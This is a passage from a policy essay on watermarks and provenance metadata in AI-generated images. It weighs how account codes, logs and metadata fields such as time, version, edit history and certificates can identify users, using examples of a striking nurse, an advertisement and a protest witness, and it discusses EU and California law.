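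Utah's S 131, one of the laws Fábrega and colleagues studied, requires disclosure of "the initial author and creator of the content". Seven of the documents in their study prohibit removing disclosures. If a compulsory watermark contained an account code, such a rule could stop the nurse from removing it to protect herself.

Access granted for one purpose can be used for another. Aremu and colleagues describe an authority that receives the detector and the account table for a single investigation. If it keeps them, it can recognise everything those accounts publish later without asking the provider again.

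Outsiders may be able to do something similar without the detector or the table. The researchers trained a classifier on up to 4,000 outputs from each of 16 accounts that had their own keys. It then identified the source of 73% of new texts and 91% of new images, against about 6% for random guessing. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell roughly to chance, so the classifier had been identifying accounts by their watermarks rather than their content. Few people publish 4,000 labelled images, but a news agency or a busy campaign group might.

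### The dots on colour prints

Colour laser printers have printed a similar code for decades. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded a pattern of yellow dots that at least one line of printers added to every page. The dots, each less than a millimetre across, recorded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service admitted making a deal with some manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters.

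The dots appear on a union leaflet as well as on a forged banknote from the same printer, and anyone who learns to read them can use them. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret US intelligence report, and outsiders read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from its dots. Investigators had already identified the leaker, Reality Winner, partly from a log of who had printed the report, so they did not need the dots, which anyone with the scan could read.

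EFF objected that the manufacturers had adopted the dots after secret meetings with governments and had not told their customers. An AI company that discloses its user marks would avoid that criticism, but its users still could not remove the marks.

A Finnish member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether the dots were legal. In the *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (2008), Commissioner Franco Frattini replied that the Commission knew of no specific law about them, but that they might violate the rights to privacy and data protection where they made individuals identifiable.

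### Keeping the link out of the picture

A provider can still trace some abuse when every picture contains only a system mark. It stores a fingerprint of each output next to the account that requested it, and deletes the entry after, say, 90 days. A victim can then take a picture to court. If the judge finds good evidence of abuse, the provider computes the picture's fingerprint, looks for a match and discloses only the matching account.

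| Design | Who can trace a picture | When tracing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Account code in the watermark | Anyone with the detector and the account table | When every copy of the table is gone |
| Session code in the watermark, 90-day table | Anyone with the detector and the table | After 90 days |
| System mark, 90-day log | The provider, or a court that orders it to search | After 90 days |
| System mark, log split between two bodies | The two bodies together | When either deletes its half |

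The 90-day log does not help someone who discovers a picture two years later. Keeping entries longer would help more victims but expose more users to data theft and speculative demands for their records. One compromise is to let a victim ask the provider to preserve a single entry while the court decides. A person should also check the fingerprint match before the provider discloses anyone's name.

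Aremu and colleagues argue that watermarks are more dangerous than logs because logs stay with the provider, while a watermark can be read wherever the picture appears. This is true of a log that contains only requests. But a provider that also logged fingerprints of its users' pictures could search the web for them, so the law would have to forbid such searches without an order. It should also require applicants for an order to submit a particular picture. Otherwise an official could ask for the name of every user who had generated a picture of a particular minister, which China's logging rules do not prevent.

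The log could be split so that no single organisation can identify a user, just as the power to open a group signature can be split. He et al. (2026) describe a Chinese system for AI agents that does this. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities but not which agents they own. The State Information Center can link each agent to a pseudonym but does not know whose it is. An authority that wants to identify an agent's owner must compel both agencies, which leaves a record at each. The researchers acknowledge that no cryptography prevents misuse, and that a state which can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Their description predates the system's public launch and contains no measurements.

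For images, the provider could hold one half, and a body independent of both the company and the government could hold the other. He and colleagues suggest choosing a design based on whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat. The nurse mainly fears her employer, so having two public bodies hold the halves might protect her well enough. A reporter investigating the police would want at least one holder to be in another country.

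A provider could also limit what a detector can read. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider gives each output a label, such as its topic, and issues detection keys that work only for certain labels. A key for sexual images would then reveal nothing about political cartoons. The protection depends on correct labels and on who decides which keys to issue.

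### The legal basis in the EU

EU law would require a separate legal basis for any of these designs, since the duty to mark AI output does not cover information about the creator (point 94 of the European Commission's guidelines). Consent would not work well as that basis, because the people most likely to abuse the service would refuse or later withdraw it.

The provider's best argument is probably that it has a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Preventing sexual abuse is such an interest, but a code in every picture would be hard to justify as necessary if a short, well-protected log worked about as well. Users could object to the log under Article 21, though the provider could refuse if it had compelling reasons. Article 10 would further restrict a list of users suspected of making illegal images, because it limits the processing of data about criminal offences.

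The EU or a member state could instead require providers to keep logs, which would give the providers a legal basis under Article 6(1)(c). Such a law would have to be proportionate. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled out the general retention of telephone and internet traffic and location data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2024), it allowed the general retention of IP addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement, provided that companies kept the different kinds of data strictly separate. Both cases concerned communications companies, and an image generator may not count as one. But the rulings suggest that a law requiring logs containing only a fingerprint, an account number and a date would be more likely to be found proportionate than one that also required providers to log everyone's prompts.

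Disclosing a user's name needs its own justification. A valid court order would require the provider to disclose it, and the court could weigh the victim's need against the user's anonymity in that case. Someone who can identify the user from a code in a public picture doesn't need a court order, so no court weighs those interests.

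## Which fields can be removed or made less precise

A company can remove most of a provenance record, or make it less precise, and still show that AI was involved, which system was used and that the record is genuine. It can easily leave out the author's name, the prompt, the device's serial number and the source thumbnails, because no marking law requires them and few readers need them. The time, the unique identifier, the edit history and the signer's certificate are harder to decide on, because each is useful evidence but can also help identify a person.

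### Field by field

The table covers records attached to a file. "EU code" means the voluntary code of practice. The EU's AI Act itself requires only the AI flag.

| Field | Purpose | Whom it can identify | Who requires it | What to do | What a reader can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag | Showing that AI was involved | Nobody alone, but it shows that a credited author used AI | EU, California, China | Keep | Nothing |
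| Type of operation | Showing what the AI did | Almost nobody | California, as "created" or "altered"; EU code encourages more detail | Keep as a broad category | The exact change |
| Provider | Showing which system was involved | The developer, if the provider is one person | California; China, as a name or code; EU code encourages it | Keep, under a trading name or code if the law allows | The legal name of a lone developer |
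| Model and version | Showing which system was involved | Users of a rare version | California, for the system; EU code leaves the model version optional | Coarsen to the main version | Whether a particular update produced the content |
| Time | Supporting a claim about time; checking the certificate | The user, through a log | California; EU code, as a time stamp | Coarsen | The order of events within the hour or day |
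| Unique identifier | Finding a fuller record or the person responsible | The user, through the provider's log | California, China, India | Make it random and store no account with it | Which account made the content |
| Edit history | Showing what changed | People it describes; an editor with unusual habits | Nobody, in full | Coarsen to categories and rough areas | The order of small edits and what was there before |
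| Source files and thumbnails | Comparing the result with the original | People whom an editor removed or blurred | Nobody | Omit, and keep the original privately | What the original looked like |
| Location | Supporting a claim about place | The photographer and the people pictured | Nobody | Replace with a proof or a place name | The exact spot |
| Device serial number | Tracing a faulty or misused device | The device's owner | Nobody | Omit | Whether two pictures came from the same device |
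| Signer's certificate | Showing that the record is genuine | Anyone who signs with a certificate of their own | EU code requires a signature; optional in China | Use a shared or single-use certificate, or later a proof | Which person or device signed |
| Deployer | Finding the person responsible | The owner of a one-person business | Nobody, in the file | Omit, unless the deployer wants to be named | Who used the AI system |
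| Author | Credit; finding the person responsible | The author | Nobody | Omit, unless the author chooses otherwise | Who made the content |
| Prompt | Showing what the user asked for | The user and anyone the prompt describes | Nobody | Omit; keep in a log only for a separate, justified purpose | What the user intended |

The provider's name should stay partly because it protects readers. IPTC (2026) points out that fact checkers now have to upload a picture by hand to each AI company's detector to find out whether that company's system made it. Each upload shows another company what they are investigating. A file that names its provider needs only one upload. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the EU code must also have a way to direct these queries to the right detector, which should help when the metadata is gone.

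The exact version is less useful. SB 1000, the bill that revised California's law, was to replace "version number" with "version information", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). That wording would seem to let a provider write "version 6" instead of "version 6.2.14". But if the records contain only "version 6", a researcher who discovers that one faulty update produced abusive pictures cannot use them to identify those pictures.

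For location, a place name signed by a newspaper is the practical choice until proofs cover the coordinates that the phone signed.

### How harmless fields combine

A precise time can help single out one picture. Suppose an image service makes 10 million pictures a day, or about 116 a second. A record that gives the time to the second could describe any of about 116 pictures. If the record also names a model version that makes 1% of the pictures, only about one picture would match.

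| Precision of the time | Candidates, any version | Candidates, version with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 116 | 1 |
| Minute | 6,944 | 69 |
| Hour | 416,667 | 4,167 |
| Day | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

The general formula is:

candidates = N × t × v

Here N is the number of pictures a day, t is the share of the day that the recorded time covers, and v is the version's share of the pictures. Each further field multiplies the result by another fraction. If one in 20 of these pictures has had an object removed, the hour, the version and the type of operation leave 10,000,000 × 1/24 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 208 pictures.

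The fields are often not independent, so one can reveal what was removed from another. If only one company is testing a version of a model, naming that version reveals where the user works. If the service offered a version for only one afternoon, naming it also reveals roughly when it was used, so rounding the time to the day hides very little.

An exact time can identify a person even to someone who hasn't seen the provider's log. Suppose one of the striking nurses uses the hospital's wifi to make her anonymous leaflet about the hospital's director. The network log shows that 30 employees connected to the image service that day, but only one at 8:14 and 20 seconds. If the leaflet's metadata includes the exact time, the hospital can pick her out, whereas the date alone would leave it with 30 suspects.

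The right precision for the time therefore depends on how many pictures the service makes. To leave at least 1,000 candidates, the large service needs a period of about 14 minutes, even for the version with a 1% share. A service that makes 2,000 pictures a day would need 50 days for a version with the same share. If it recorded only the product name and not the version, 12 hours would be enough, so a small provider gains most by making the version less precise.

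### Rounding the time

For a large service, rounding the timestamp to the hour is a good compromise. California requires a time as well as a date, so a date alone would probably not comply, but it doesn't specify how precise the time must be. Where only the EU code applies, the provider could round to the day.

Rounding the time in a record is pointless if the signature's timestamp is still precise to the second. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to time-stamp the signed information on systems that know the time, but don't specify the precision. A provider would therefore need a timestamp service that will sign a rounded time. It could instead sign many pictures together at the end of each hour, but users won't want to wait for their pictures.

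Software also uses the signing time to check that the certificate was valid then. A date alone is precise enough for a certificate that lasts a year, except on its first and last days. It is too vague for a certificate that lasts a day or less, or for a picture signed on the day an authority revoked the certificate.

A rounded time also makes some disputes impossible to settle. Suppose a company announces a new car at 10:20, and someone claims to have made a nearly identical AI picture earlier that morning. A record showing only "10:00 to 11:00" can't show whether the picture came first. People who expect such a dispute should be able to choose to record the exact time, but it is a poor default for everyone else.

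### Why an identifier defeats rounding

A unique identifier matches only one of the day's 10 million entries, so anyone with a log linking identifiers to accounts can find the user immediately, however vague the time and version are. Rounding still protects the nurse from the hospital, which has no such log, but not from anyone who obtains the provider's log.

Removing the identifier would not solve this, because other parts of a signed record are also unique. If the provider stores the picture's hash or the signature next to the account, either can link the picture to the account just as well. A stored fingerprint can do the same, even if the file has no metadata. The contents of the provider's log therefore matter more than whether the file has an identifier.

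Even if the identifier isn't linked to an account, it can be used to recover a record that a platform has stripped. A random number that points to a record with no personal data is enough for this. Few providers could omit the identifier anyway, because California, China and C2PA all require one.

A short-lived log of fingerprints can help deepfake victims find the maker, so the provider has no good reason to also link the identifier to an account.

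Even a log without identifiers or fingerprints can expose someone who publishes a series of pictures. Suppose the service has 20 million accounts, and the date and version of one picture narrow them to 50,000, or one in 400. If the same pseudonymous artist publishes a second picture from another day, only about 125 unrelated accounts would match both pictures by chance. With a third picture, probably none would. Real users have habits, so more accounts would overlap, but rounding still wouldn't reliably protect an artist who publishes every week, so the provider should delete the old entries.

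### How much of the edit history to keep

There is a strong case for keeping a detailed edit history. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited and, when possible, thumbnails of the source files. They are concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. For example, a propagandist could take a real photograph of police violence, use AI to retouch a patch of sky and post the result. The AI flag would be accurate, but many viewers would conclude that the whole scene was fake. The attack is much less likely to work if the record shows that only the sky was edited.

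That argument supports recording the area and the type of edit, but it does not require a written description of what was there before. If the freelance photographer erased a man from the strike photograph, someone with another picture taken at the same moment could use exact coordinates to find him and see who he was. A less precise entry, such as "Object removed, lower left, 3% of the picture", would tell readers most of what they need. But if a placard was also in the lower left, they could not tell whether the edit had changed its words. A fact checker could settle that by examining the original at the newspaper's office.

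The order of the edits is more contentious. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) would require each company to keep the existing information about systems and add its own marking to the chain. The order can matter when several organisations handle a file, because readers may want to know, for example, whether the photographer's AI tool or the newspaper's removed the man.

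The order of edits within one session seldom matters, and a long, unusual sequence can point to one editor. The EU code recommends combining several operations by the same AI system into one entry to reduce complexity, which also helps privacy. The best solution is probably to give each organisation one entry that lists broad categories of edits, and to keep those entries in order. Readers would know that the newspaper edited the picture after the photographer did, but not how many times the photographer sharpened it or when.

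Software has to make these choices before it signs, because C2PA does not allow anyone to redact the edit list later. The EU code allows detectors to report how much of a picture the AI changed and where. A provider could give readers this information without writing it into every copy, but only while its detector remained available.

### What the certificate must show

An AI company normally signs pictures made on its servers with its own certificate. It uses the same certificate for many users, so the certificate doesn't identify any of them. A certificate can identify a user when it belongs to one person or a single device.

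In those cases, readers need to know what kind of signer was involved. Young and colleagues want certificates to reflect accurately how secure a device or program is, because software on an ordinary computer is easier to manipulate than a protected chip in a camera. Thousands of phones share the same security level, so a certificate can include it without identifying any of them. The simplest choice is a newspaper's own certificate for its pictures and a single-use certificate for pictures from phones.

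Readers can then no longer judge a signer by past work. A photographer who has signed honest pictures for ten years looks the same as one who started yesterday, and nobody outside the newspaper can tell whether three suspicious pictures came from the same person. Photographers who want a public reputation should be free to use a lasting certificate, under their own name or a pseudonym.

When an AI program runs on the user's own computer, a signing key unique to that computer would identify it, but if every copy shares a key, somebody will extract it and sign whatever they like. Bontcheva and colleagues excuse signatories from protecting keys where local use makes this impossible, so a shared key is acceptable under the code. The weak signature does limited damage, since few people want to falsely label their own pictures as AI-made. But someone could forge one to discredit a genuine photograph,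 so checking software should show that such a signature is weak evidence.

### An advertisement and a witness's photograph

Suppose a hotel chain commissions an advertisement, and the agency uses AI to generate a picture of a fictional family beside a fictional pool. According to the European Commission, if the hotel chain leaves the decisions about AI to the agency, the agency is the deployer, not the hotel chain. The agency's employees are not separate deployers, so there is no legal reason to name the designer who typed the prompt. The Commission also requires marks only on the final output of a closed production process, so the record can leave out rejected drafts.

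Suppose that during the nurses' strike, a man waiting for a bus photographs a police officer hitting a nurse. He uses an AI tool to blur the other nurses' faces and sends the picture to the newspaper. The original photograph and the blurred copy need different records.

| Field | Advertisement | Witness's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag and operation | Created by AI | Photograph; faces blurred |
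| Provider and version | Provider and main version | Only if the law requires them |
| Time | Hour | Minute |
| Place | None | Name of the hospital |
| Signer | AI provider | Newspaper |
| Held privately | Prompt | Original file |

For the advertisement, the main risk is that customers will believe the pool is real. The AI flag and a visible label address that risk. A location would be meaningless because the picture wasn't taken anywhere. Naming the agency in the file would do little harm, but it is unnecessary because the advertisement already names the hotel chain, so customers know where to complain. A magazine that wants evidence that it checked the picture can download a signed result from the provider's detector, as the EU code allows, without adding anything to the published file.

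Without the prompt, an actress who thinks the mother by the pool looks like her can't find out from the file whether the designer asked for her likeness. The agency should keep a copy of the prompt at least while the advertisement is running, so that a court can see it.

Whether the attack happened matters much more than the AI edit to the witness's photograph. A label saying only that AI was used would do harm, because the police could use it to dismiss the picture as fake. The EU does not require that label, since blurring faces counts as standard editing. The label "Faces blurred" is also voluntary there, but it tells readers what they need to know.

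California may be stricter, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000 does not list blurring a face among minor modifications. If the witness blurs faces with a generative AI system, the system may therefore have to add all of California's compulsory fields. If the system runs on a company's servers, the company also receives the unblurred faces. An ordinary blur filter on his phone avoids both problems.

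The time and place need more precision here than in the advertisement. The officer and his colleagues already know when and where he hit the nurse, and the camera angle shows roughly where the witness stood, so hiding the minute and the hospital would deprive readers of evidence without concealing much from the police. But if security cameras show five people at the bus stop holding up phones during that minute, the seconds and exact coordinates could show which of them took the picture.

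The most dangerous fields are those that identify an unknown man at a bus stop. A serial number, a reused certificate or the hash in the phone's manifest could link the picture to his phone. The newspaper should therefore publish a new file under its own signature, without the phone's manifest or any thumbnails.

Readers then have to take the newspaper's word that a phone took the picture and that only the blur has changed. A proof linking the two versions could make them less reliant on the newspaper once it becomes practical. Until then, the newspaper can keep the original with a trusted organisation abroad and let an independent expert examine it. The newspaper should agree with the witness beforehand on who may see the original, because a court could use it to confirm the attack or to identify him.
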